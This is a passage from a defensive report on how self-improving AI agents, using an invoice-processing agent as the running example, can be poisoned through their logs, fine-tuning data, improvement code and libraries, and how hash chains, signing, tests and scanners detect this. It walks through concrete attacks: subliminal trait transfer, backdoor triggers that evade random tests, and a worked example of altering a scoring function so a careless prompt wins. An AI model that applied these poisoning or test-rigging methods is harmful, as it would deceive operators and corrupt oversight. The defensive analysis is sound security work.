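*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this condition with small models whose exact training history was known. The table covers pairs of 160-million-parameter models. A run counts as a success if the student favoured the target animal more than every student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher did.

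| What teacher and student had in common | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger and more reliable.

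An operator that fine-tunes on its own log usually meets this condition, because it trains the same model that wrote the answers. Suppose a poisoned system prompt made the invoice agent favour one supplier for a month. The operator discovers it, restores the old prompt, deletes every session that mentions the supplier and fine-tunes on the rest. Some of the preference could still pass into the weights. However, none of these studies tested this on an application's log, and a preference for an animal is very different from a biased payment decision.

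Filtering training data by content may not stop unwanted traits from passing to the fine-tuned model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models biased toward a particular animal faithfully paraphrased ordinary text. Students built on the same model as the teacher became up to 19.1 points more likely to prefer that animal after training on the paraphrases, and the effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference. The study suggests that operators record which model produced each piece of data and test that model for unwanted traits.

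Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the danger. They found that the effect depended on the LoRA rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues did produce it in a small model by training all the weights. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. This dependence may not protect an operator much, because an application often uses the same system prompt in its logs and in production.

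A deliberate version of the attack is less fragile. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Students from other model families, including GPT-4.1, still showed the same admiration after being fine-tuned on the remaining answers. None of 11 defences applied to the data reliably stopped this, including having another model paraphrase every answer and giving a filter a full description of the attack.

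This attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned data, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and most of the experiments used only poisoned data. This may be because a general attitude has no trigger, so ordinary answers to the same kinds of request weaken it. A single clerk would struggle to supply enough examples, but a poisoned system prompt could influence nearly every session in the log.

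### Commercial services today

The published attacks on hosted fine-tuning cover only a few models, and the main study that varied the number of poisoned examples used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests, but they couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training procedure. Draganov and colleagues showed that GPT-4.1, a newer hosted model, is also vulnerable, although to a different attack that requires poisoning much more of the data.

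OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, which will make further tests harder. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. A customer wrote in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini could still be fine-tuned. Tessl, a software vendor, reports that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

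None of the studies above attacked those two services, so it is unclear how many poisoned sessions a current Gemini or Claude model would need, whether the providers' checks would catch them, or whether an attack could plant a harmful sequence of tool calls instead of a phrase or a preference. No one has publicly tested Hillel and colleagues' vote attack on a commercial service.

OpenAI will keep running existing fine-tuned models until it retires their base models. An operator who depends on a fine-tuned model will then have to train a replacement, probably on the same log. If nobody has found the poisoned sessions by then, the replacement will be trained on them too.

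## Tampering with the code that does the improving

An attacker who poisons a log has to get sessions past the filter and then lead a model to draw the wrong lesson from them. Someone who can edit the improvement code can skip both steps. The invoice operator's improvement code might be a few hundred lines that run once a night, and nobody has much reason to read them while the agent seems to work.

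### What a small change to each part would do

If 15 of the day's 600 sessions are doctored, a random draw of 30 will rarely include three of them, but an altered filter could include all 15 on the first night. The attacker may not even need doctored sessions. If the filter passed on only the sessions about suppliers who deliver in instalments, the optimizer model would receive a batch of genuine traces in which the agent correctly approved an invoice that didn't match its purchase order. Such traces are most misleading when they fill the whole batch, which an attacker can arrange by altering the filter but rarely by acting as a user.

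The scoring function determines what counts as success in every later step, which is why a score that secretly rewarded harm did so much damage in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. An attacker could cause a milder effect by changing one weight or adding a rule that skips certain cases.

Every night, the code sends the optimizer model the same fixed instructions along with the traces. An added sentence telling the model to treat complaints about delays as the most serious failures would push the skill toward fewer checks. This is probably the least reliable place to tamper, because the model still has to follow the instruction and might refuse an openly harmful one.

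The comparison step tests the old version against the new one and keeps the winner. Reversing it takes a single character, but the agent would soon become visibly worse. Changing the rule for ties would be harder to notice. A line that affects one rare supplier usually changes nothing in the tests, so by itself it would tie, and a strict rule like SkillOpt's would discard it. If the code accepted ties, the line would go in. (The strict rule didn't stop Luo and colleagues' backdoor, perhaps because the same revisions also contained useful advice.)

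The publishing step copies the winner to the place from which agents load it. Code added to this step could insert a line into the text after the tests have finished. The test results would be accurate for the text that was tested, but agents would use a different one. The optimizer model would have no chance to reject the line that night. The next night it would receive the line as part of the current skill, which SkillClaw's optimizer treats as the source of truth.

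All these parts rely on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. A library normally runs with the same permissions as the program that imports it. A malicious one could read the traces and the operator's API keys, and could change the behaviour of any other part while the program runs, without changing the operator's own files.

### How an altered score picks the worse prompt

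Suppose the operator tests two prompts on 100 old invoices for which an accountant has recorded the right answers. Eighty match their purchase orders and 20 contain an error. The careful prompt is in use, and the hasty prompt is the new candidate.

| | Careful prompt | Hasty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices approved, out of 80 | 76 | 79 |
| Faulty invoices caught, out of 20 | 18 | 6 |
| Honest score: share of all 100 correct | 0.94 | 0.85 |
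| Altered score: faulty invoices left out | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Before the tampering, the careful prompt scores higher and stays in use. The attacker adds one condition that drops the faulty invoices from the calculation, which a reviewer could easily mistake for routine data cleaning. The hasty prompt now scores higher, although it misses 14 of the 20 faulty invoices, and the operator's report shows an improvement from 0.95 to 0.99. Comparing the report with yesterday's wouldn't help much either, because the careful prompt's score has only moved from 0.94 to 0.95.

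The attacker doesn't have to leave the faulty invoices out completely. If each one counts w times as much as a matching invoice, the score is

score = (approved + w × caught) / (80 + 20w)

The hasty prompt scores higher when 79 + 6w > 76 + 18w, or w < 0.25. With w at 0.2, it scores 0.955 to the other prompt's 0.948. A developer could do the same damage by accident, by choosing such a weight after reasoning that most invoices are fine.

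### More access, but less work

A clerk or supplier can't normally make any of these changes. The attacker needs a developer's account, control of the system that builds and releases the software, or a way to alter one of the libraries.

With that access, tampering with the code is easier than poisoning a log. An edit to the publishing step works the first time, so the attacker doesn't have to plant several sessions that support one another. The edit also doesn't depend on the optimizer model's judgement, because the added code can write to a file without going through the model. In Chen and colleagues' trials, that model was GPT-5.4, and it usually left the attacker's server out of the skill.

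The attacker can also falsify the test results. When someone poisons only the log, the tests still work and may reveal a general decline. But the program that computes the scores often also writes the report, and an altered version can hide the decline. A suspicious engineer who reran the altered program would get the same wrong number.

Cleaning the log doesn't undo this attack, since the altered code would produce another bad skill even from clean sessions. The operator has to restore both the code and whatever it wrote. The code is easier to check than the log, because it changes rarely and has earlier versions to compare it with, while the log grows by 600 sessions a day.

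### Two failures of Grok

The public cases below involve prompts, code and packages around language models. None of the sources shows that the target was an improvement loop, but the cases are evidence of how people get into the surrounding software and how much a small change there can do.

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its prompt without authorization, according to the xAI statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and the bot kept bringing up "white genocide". xAI already required prompt changes to be reviewed, but the person who made this one bypassed the review. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system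 prompts* (2025) notes that xAI didn't disclose who did it.

It was the second such case in three months. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved prompt change. According to xAI, both changes were deliberate. An insider who did the same to an improvement loop would bypass its tests and write directly to the published prompt.

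Grok's failure in July 2025 seems to have been an accident. On July 8, the bot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk first said that it had been too compliant with users' prompts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI's investigation later traced the failure instead to an update to code upstream of the bot. The update brought deprecated instructions back into use at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was live for 16 hours. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

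xAI had promised in May to publish Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change. That evidently didn't prevent the July failure, because the old instructions came in through code.

The evidence for what caused the May and July failures is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in clearing its model. But xAI could at least check, because it makes both the model and the code around it. If the invoice agent failed in the same way, its operator would find it much harder to rule out the model.

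### Amazon's coding extension

Also in July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that runs inside the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token in the configuration of its build service. The token's permissions were too broad, and the attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository. AWS's release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

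According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the added code ran when a developer opened the extension and was meant to call the assistant's command-line program. A syntax error stopped the call from working. AWS found that the code had changed nothing in customers' environments, and the company replaced the token and released a clean version.

This malicious attack failed because the attacker made a mistake. An improvement loop that publishes automatically has the same weakness, since anyone who can write to the place it publishes from can reach every user.

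### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program call models from many companies in one format. Improvement code may use such a package to call models for the agent's test runs, the scoring and the optimizer, so the text of all these calls passes through the package.

On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programs get their libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner used in the company's build system. The attacker apparently used stolen credentials to upload the versions directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

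FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the second version included a file that Python runs every time it starts, even during installation, so the malware ran even if a program didn't use LiteLLM. The attacker made a mistake here too, and the malware kept launching copies of itself, which is how people noticed it.

Accounts of the scale differ. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the repository, so its figures are probably the most reliable. Automated systems can download a package many times, so the number of downloads isn't the number of victims.

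Exposure depended mostly on whether a program required a fixed version of LiteLLM or accepted the newest one. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM directly, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations at the time were fetching the latest version.

### Whether it reached prompt optimizers

DSPy, the framework that searches for the best-scoring prompts, used LiteLLM to call models, so someone who installed only DSPy could also have received the malicious code. The company behind Prodigy, a tool for labelling training data, warned its customers of this risk because Prodigy's company plugins depended on DSPy. Its server logs showed no installations of the plugins during the affected period.

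It is less clear whether a fresh installation of DSPy would have picked up a malicious version of LiteLLM. The release notes for DSPy 3.2.1 list the removal of an upper limit on the LiteLLM version, but they don't show whether that limit was in force on March 24 or would have excluded the two malicious versions. DSPy 3.5.0 no longer needs LiteLLM to run.

LangWatch, which sells tools for monitoring and testing agents, runs its scoring software through LiteLLM, the compromised package. Rogerio (2026) explains in *A note on the LiteLLM vulnerability* that the company was not affected because it installs from lock files, which fix the exact version of every library.

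So the compromise could have reached prompt optimizers and scoring programs, but none of these sources reports that it changed a prompt or a score. The malware was built to steal credentials, and an attacker with an operator's cloud keys could later edit the log or the improvement code.

### A second compromise, and an accident

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but an attacker got through again. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 on October 21, 2026. The attacker used three engineers' accounts, one to change the pipeline and start the release, another to approve it and a third to delete the records, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The changed pipeline took its source from a repository whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen. IT-Administrator's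 *LiteLLM* adds that the official public source for that version didn't contain the malware, so customers could not have found it by reading that source.

The engineers' access tokens seem to have come from a conversation log. LiteLLM said that Claude Code sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, and that an internal LiteLLM server had been recording responses. The company believed the attacker got into that server and took the tokens from its logs. It later warned that parts of its early account were wrong or incomplete. But the route is plausible, so an intruder who can only read a log may find the credentials needed to change the code. In March, LiteLLM had already disclosed a separate flaw that could copy API keys into traces.

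A library can also change prompts by accident. For six days in July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM moved system messages to a different part of the request when customers ran Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers remained correct, but the provider could reuse less stored work from earlier requests. Daily spending rose two- to threefold for the customers who reported the problem, whereas a malicious change to the wording might not have affected the bill.

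### A compiler that reinserts its own flaw

In 1984, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a flaw that survives after someone deletes it from the source code. His example was a compiler, a program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code that a computer runs. A compiler is often written in the language it translates, so programmers use the old version to build the new one.

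In Thompson's argument, the attacker alters a compiler in two ways. The altered compiler adds a secret password when it translates the login program, and it adds both alterations when it translates a new version of the compiler. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code, because the altered compiler will put both alterations into every later version. Someone could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

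This argument doesn't apply to the invoice operator's improvement code, because the skill it writes doesn't rewrite that code. Restoring clean copies of both removes the flaw. The argument applies when a loop can revise its own code. Some operators already let a coding agent read traces and then change the harness, which could include the scoring function. If an attacker adds a line to that agent's instructions telling it to leave faulty invoices out of the score, and an engineer repairs the scoring function but overlooks the instructions, the agent will reintroduce the fault at its next revision.

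The engineer could have read those instructions, but Thompson's flaw is harder to find because it exists only in machine code. In an improvement loop, the nearest equivalents are a compiled library, a model fine-tuned on the log, and the hosted model that writes the revisions. If the hosted model tended to write the faulty rule, cleaning the operator's files would help only until the next revision.

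The October malware was a little like this. It was compiled, and it ran whenever Python started. LiteLLM told victims not to begin the clean-up with pip, the standard tool for removing Python packages, because pip runs on Python and would have triggered the malware again. But nothing suggests that the malware copied itself into later versions of LiteLLM, and the recommended fix was to rebuild the environment with a clean version.

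A language model also passes on a flaw less reliably than a compiler, which makes the same change every time. If an agent preserved a flaw in 90% of its rewrites, and each version depended on the one before, the flaw would survive ten rewrites only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The same variability rules out the best-known test for Thompson's flaw, which David A. Wheeler proposed in 2005. In that test, a user rebuilds the compiler from its source, starting with a second, unrelated compiler, and checks that the result matches the original bit for bit. Two language models that had not been tampered with would still write different code from the same traces, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

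## What the operator can check in its logs, code and new prompts

The operator can't inspect the hosted model's internals, but it holds its own logs, code and prompts as files and can check every byte of them. Well-understood methods that take little effort show whether anyone has changed a stored trace or program, but not whether a trace was already poisoned when the application recorded it. To check for that, the operator needs tests, reviewers and automatic filters, all of which are fallible.

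### Edits to stored traces

Suppose the invoice agent skipped the purchase-order check in 40 sessions last month, and ten of them ended in a complaint about a wrong payment. An accurate log shows the optimizer model that this shortcut fails a quarter of the time. An intruder who can write to the log could mark the ten failures as successes, or delete them and leave 30 successes out of 30. Deletion is probably harder to notice, because a reviewer who reads every remaining trace will find nothing false. The intruder could also insert sessions that never took place, and a few a night may be enough to mislead the optimizer model.

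Even without an intruder, some operators may discard their own counterexamples. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that a store which keeps only successes can lose the refusals, failures and corrections that show where a lesson stops applying. It recommends checking each new lesson against such evidence, but doesn't claim this is a proven defence.

### A chain of three records

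A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number that changes when the text changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working log in which each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous entry's hash. The first entry uses a fixed value in place of a previous hash. A small program recalculates the whole chain and reports the first entry whose hash doesn't match.

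In a toy version that can be worked by hand, each trace is the invoice number followed by 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Its hash is the last three digits of (37 × the previous hash) + the trace. With a starting value of 500 and a first trace of 2011 (invoice 201, a success), the sum is 37 × 500 + 2011 = 20,511, so the first hash is 511.

| Trace | Hash in the original log | Hash if invoice 202 becomes a success | Hash if someone deletes invoice 202 |
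|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice 201, success (2011) | 511 | 511 | 511 |
| Invoice 202, failure (2020) | 927 | 928 | None |
| Invoice 203, success (2031) | 330 | 367 | 938 |

If an intruder changes only the outcome of invoice 202, the checking program calculates a hash of 928 where the log has 927. If the intruder corrects that hash too, the mismatch moves to invoice 203. If the intruder recalculates all the hashes, the log is internally consistent but ends in 367 instead of 330. The operator can detect that change only if it kept a copy of 330 somewhere the intruder can't write.

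The intruder could easily cheat the toy function by adjusting another digit until the last hash was 330 again. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

The copy could go to a separate cloud account or to the client firms. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring an agent's log on a blockchain. It also points out that AWS's CloudTrail, which produces its own hashes for cloud logs, requires trust in AWS. CloudTrail's hashes would be enough against a dishonest employee of the invoice operator, but not in a dispute with AWS.

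The improvement code runs every night on that day's sessions. If the operator saves the latest hash only once a day, just before the run, an intruder can edit the afternoon's traces beforehand, and the saved hash will match the edited versions. Saving it every few minutes prevents most such edits. Even then, the chain protects only the entries written before a break-in, because anyone who controls the program that writes the traces can write false ones with correct hashes.

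Conversation logs also change for legitimate reasons. A clerk may ask for a second version of an answer, which creates a branch in the conversation, or a client may demand that the operator delete its data. *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable chat transcripts, notes that ordinary secure logs don't handle such branches and deletions. An operator can append late ratings as new entries instead of editing old ones. It can also chain only the hash of each trace and store the text elsewhere. If someone deletes the text, the chain stays intact and the remaining hash shows that text is missing, so the operator can ask who deleted it and why.

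### What a Merkle tree adds

Checking one old trace in a chain means recalculating every hash from that trace to the end. A Merkle tree makes this much quicker. The program hashes each trace, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. To prove that a trace belongs to the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash for each level of the tree. The invoice operator's sessions produce 18,000 traces in a month, which need about 15 levels, so at 32 bytes per hash the proof is about 480 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of 3 kilobytes.

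A client firm could therefore confirm that the log contains its sessions as it remembers them, without seeing anyone else's invoices. The tree also allows a short proof that today's log begins with all of yesterday's log, unchanged. An intruder who had deleted the ten complaints couldn't produce that proof.

The same method works for memory. *MemMark* (2026) describes a system that adds a hash of each recorded memory decision to a tree for the session and signs the tree's root. An operator can then check one record even if others are missing.

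### Linking a prompt to its code and traces

A hash shows that a file has changed, and a digital signature shows whose key approved it. A developer signs the improvement code with a private key, and the nightly job checks the signature before running the code. This would stop someone who edited the scoring function directly on the server, but not someone who got the release system to sign the bad version, as happened to LiteLLM in October 2026.

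In-toto, which Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, extends signing to a sequence of steps. The owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which files pass from one to the next. Each step produces a signed record with the hashes of its inputs and outputs, and a program checks that the records fit together. A plan for the invoice skill might look like this.

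| Step | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Select | The log's root hash, the selection code | 30 traces |
| Write | The 30 traces, the current skill, the optimizer's instructions | A candidate skill |
| Test | The candidate, the test cases, the scoring code | A test report |
| Publish | The candidate, the test report | The file that agents load |

If an attacker changed the publishing step to add a line after the tests, the published file would no longer match the tested one. An altered filter would show up as an unfamiliar version of the selection code. Records like these might also have exposed the October attack on LiteLLM, because the build used source code from a look-alike repository. But the attacker had three engineers' accounts, and if those accounts could sign the steps or change the plan, the records would have shown no mismatch.

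The writing step is the hardest to verify. The operator can't check it by running it again, because a language model writes something different each time. The record can show which model the operator requested, but it can't prove that the provider ran that model. Proof would require something like a signed statement from the provider's hardware.

### Genuine records of malicious sessions

A supplier could write an invoice meant to mislead the optimizer. The application would store the text exactly as it arrived, and the chain would protect it from then on. The approved filter would select the trace, the approved code would send it to the optimizer model, and a bad line would enter the skill with all its signatures valid.

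Chen and colleagues object to software provenance in general because a check of the skill's origin correctly shows that the operator's own program wrote it, even when an attacker supplied the evidence. They want each new line to carry more history, including the sessions that support and contradict it, the groups of users who contributed those sessions, the optimizer version and the exact change in the text.

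They also tried a gate that uses some of this history. It accepts a new rule only if the supporting sessions come from at least three users and three groups of users, with no single group supplying the majority. It also penalizes sessions whose wording overlaps heavily. Without the gate, three poisoned sessions in a batch of 30, all from one group, put the attack's data-leaking step into the skill in 25 of 25 trials. The gate blocked all 25. It also accepted the one harmless rule they tested, which had support from five sessions by varied users.

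This result is promising, but it comes from a pilot. We can infer almost nothing from one accepted rule about how many useful revisions the gate would reject. The experiment also assumed that the sessions supporting each rule had already been identified, which could be difficult in a real log. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated accounts could imitate independent users. An attacker would need three or more accounts that appear unrelated, and a language model could easily vary the wording between them.

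The invoice operator could make this harder by counting client firms instead of user accounts, since inventing a company with a contract is more difficult than registering another clerk. But a supplier could still send the same misleading invoice to five client firms, where five honest, unconnected clerks would upload it. The gate would count five independent contributors, although all the text came from one source. To catch this, the operator would have to count who wrote the documents inside the traces as well as who opened the sessions.

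### Comparing the old version with the new one

The operator also needs to test what a revision does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes running a fixed set of cases through the current agent and the proposed one, and comparing their behaviour before the change takes effect. An attacker who contributes sessions can't influence fixed cases, unlike the tests that SkillClaw draws from the day's log. The operator should keep the fixed cases away from the improvement code and include some in which the right action is to refuse or to stop and ask.

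*SkillSentry* (2026) describes a more targeted comparison that runs the task with and without the skill in a small artificial environment designed to trigger a suspected behaviour. If the harm appears only with the skill, the skill is the likely cause, even if its text looks harmless. This method depends on a person or program first suspecting the right behaviour.

A person can also read the change. One night's revision to a skill may be only a few lines, so a sentence that makes an exception for a named supplier ought to stand out. The reader should also see the traces behind each line, because signs of poisoning that are obvious in the traces can be hard to see in the finished skill. Ying and colleagues also tried a simple search for suspicious patterns, which flagged 44.6% of the poisoned traces but only 11.0% of the skills made from them. As with the results from their language model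 judge, the true gap is probably smaller.

### How many tests it takes

Whether tests reveal a problem depends mostly on how often the problem appears. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, fake ratings raised the share of harmful answers from 7% to 30%. From 100 requests that a safe model should refuse, the operator should expect about 7 harmful answers with the old prompt and about 30 with the poisoned one. An alarm set at 16 harmful answers would go off in about one run in 640 if the true rate was still 7%, and would miss the rise to 30% in about one run in 2,500. The test has to use requests that a safe model should refuse, because a hundred ordinary questions about invoices might not include any.

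A backdoor that responds to one request in 1,000 is much harder to find. The chance that N random tests include at least one triggering request is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

With 100 tests, P, the chance that the trigger comes up at least once, is about 10%. To reach 95%, the operator needs N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 tests. Running each test on both the old and the new version takes 6,000 runs for every nightly revision, ten times the application's real traffic of 600 sessions. Even if the trigger comes up, somebody still has to notice that the answer was wrong.

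Choosing the tests carefully helps a great deal. If the trigger is the name of one of 1,000 suppliers, the operator can cover every name in 1,000 tests by trying a faulty invoice from each supplier. But an attacker can choose a trigger that honest customers never use, such as the special worksheet name in Luo and colleagues' spreadsheet tests. Random tests drawn from ordinary requests would be very unlikely to include it, however many the operator ran. Reading the skill would be more likely to reveal the trigger, since the rule has to mention it somewhere.

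### Limited release and rollback

Sending the new skill to a tenth of sessions first limits the damage from a bad revision and should reveal common faults, but it is less likely to reveal rare ones. A tenth of the invoice operator's traffic is 60 sessions a day, so a trigger found in one request in 1,000 would appear about once every 17 days, and a week's trial would miss it about two times in three. If the program writes a new skill every night, the operator would also have to slow that cycle to fit in a trial of a week or more.

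An operator that keeps every version can roll back easily, but it has to know how far. Suppose a poisoned line enters the skill on the 3rd of the month and an accountant discovers the fraud on the 20th. Restoring the version from the 19th may not help, because ordinary updates don't reliably remove a backdoor. The operator has to restore the version from the 2nd and lose 17 nights of improvements, or remove the bad line by hand and hope it was the only one. Records that link each version to its traces would help the operator find the right date.

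In those 17 days the agent handled about 10,200 sessions while following the poisoned skill. Some of them may show the harmful step succeeding, so an update that uses them could put the step back into the restored skill. The operator should exclude these sessions from later batches, and should also deal with any memory entries and fine-tuned models made from them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* finds the same weakness in a proposed quarantine for malicious skills, which relies on signatures and a log of admissions. The quarantine keeps agents from retrieving the bad skill again but doesn't repair the skills already derived from it.

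### Skill scanners

Public collections of skills already use automatic scanners to find malicious ones, and an operator could run the same scanners on each night's revision. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six scanners on 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. Some scanners use only fixed rules, while others also use a language model. The table shows some of the results.

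| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
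| skill-vetter | Agent using Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall result and cost about a tenth of a cent per skill. If it performed equally well on the invoice operator's revisions, it would raise about 23 false alarms a year, which a small team could handle. Most of its alarms would still be false. If one revision in 100 were poisoned, it would raise about nine correct alarms and 62 false ones per 1,000 revisions. After a few months, people may start ignoring the warnings.

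The agent-based scanners often missed a malicious skill because they dismissed the behaviour they had found. Across three models, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those cases it had judged the behaviour harmless or outside its task. False alarms often came from sensitive but legitimate actions. For example, one scanner blocked a telephone skill for sending an API key to the service that had issued it. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address such errors and improved its combined score in eight of nine settings.

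Scanners also tend to flag safeguards as threats. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), 23% to 29% of warnings in most of the tested set-ups were for instructions that made the agent more careful. The share was 13% for Cisco's scanner with a language model. An operator that automatically deleted every flagged line could therefore remove its own safety rules.

These results vary widely between tests. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model raised the number of harmless skills flagged to 40. When the scanner ran without a language model, the study counted any warning as a detection, whereas Yang and colleagues counted only serious warnings, which probably explains part of the difference between their results. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues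 (2026) found that the same scanner caught only 2.5% of malicious skills and flagged 1.1% of harmless ones.

Developers' own tests can be especially misleading. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduces a scanner called SkillFortify and reports no false alarms on 270 skills that the test's designers had generated to be harmless. On Wang and colleagues' broader collection, SkillFortify flagged 49.9% of harmless skills and caught 25.3% of malicious ones. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier, which did very well on skills from familiar sources. On unfamiliar sources, it still caught 95.6% of malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of harmless ones.

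False alarms were also common in other comparisons. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that a scanner called ClawVet flagged 756 of 1,500 harmless skills, even at the threshold that worked best on the test. *SkillSentry* reports that NVIDIA's scanner caught every malicious skill after attackers had disguised the code, but it also flagged 80% to 93% of harmless skills.

An operator would probably do worse than any of these figures suggest, because most of the test skills contained recognizable attacks such as credential theft or hidden code. A poisoned invoice skill might contain only a plain sentence about which invoices to accept. One of Yang and colleagues' test sets is closer to this case, with malicious skills written in ordinary language. Cisco's rules caught 7.5% of them, and adding Qwen3.6 raised this to 96.8%. So a language model seems necessary, but even a good one can't tell from the text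 alone whether a supplier delivers in instalments. Luo and colleagues scanned nine backdoored skills from each of their two learning programs and concluded that their attack evades such scanners.

### Memory filters

Filters for memory entries have similar trouble with harmless-looking statements. Torres and colleagues tested DataFilter, a model trained to find prompt injection, on their poisoned emails and invitations, and it detected none of them. They also tested A-MAC, which filters memories by usefulness and doesn't look for attacks, and it let through 84% of the false memories on average. A false account number looks very useful, so this kind of filter is unlikely to reject one.

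Their own filter, AM-Sentry, did much better at its strictest setting, but its false alarms depended on the model that ran it. At the loosest setting, Llama 3.1 8B blocked both legitimate and malicious memories, and the agent became less useful. Torres and colleagues measured this loss through the agent's later answers and don't report how many legitimate memories the filter rejected. An operator can measure that by running the filter on a few hundred old entries that people have checked.

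### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has some related requirements for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require hash chains or any other protection against tampering. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks that manipulate training data.

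This wording doesn't clearly cover a program that rewrites prompts. Fine-tuning on a log clearly involves training data, but an agent whose weights never change might not count as a system that continues to learn, even if its skill file changes every night. The operator of a hiring agent would be unwise to rely on that reading, because a rewritten skill can create the loop that Article 15 describes. The invoice agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

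The duties also don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### What OWASP advises

OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) is voluntary but addresses the operator's problem more directly. It lists memory and context poisoning as a separate risk and advises operators to scan new memory entries, keep different users' memories apart, record where entries came from and keep snapshots for rollback. For the software around the agent, it recommends signing prompts and tool definitions, pinning their exact versions by hash and releasing changes in stages.

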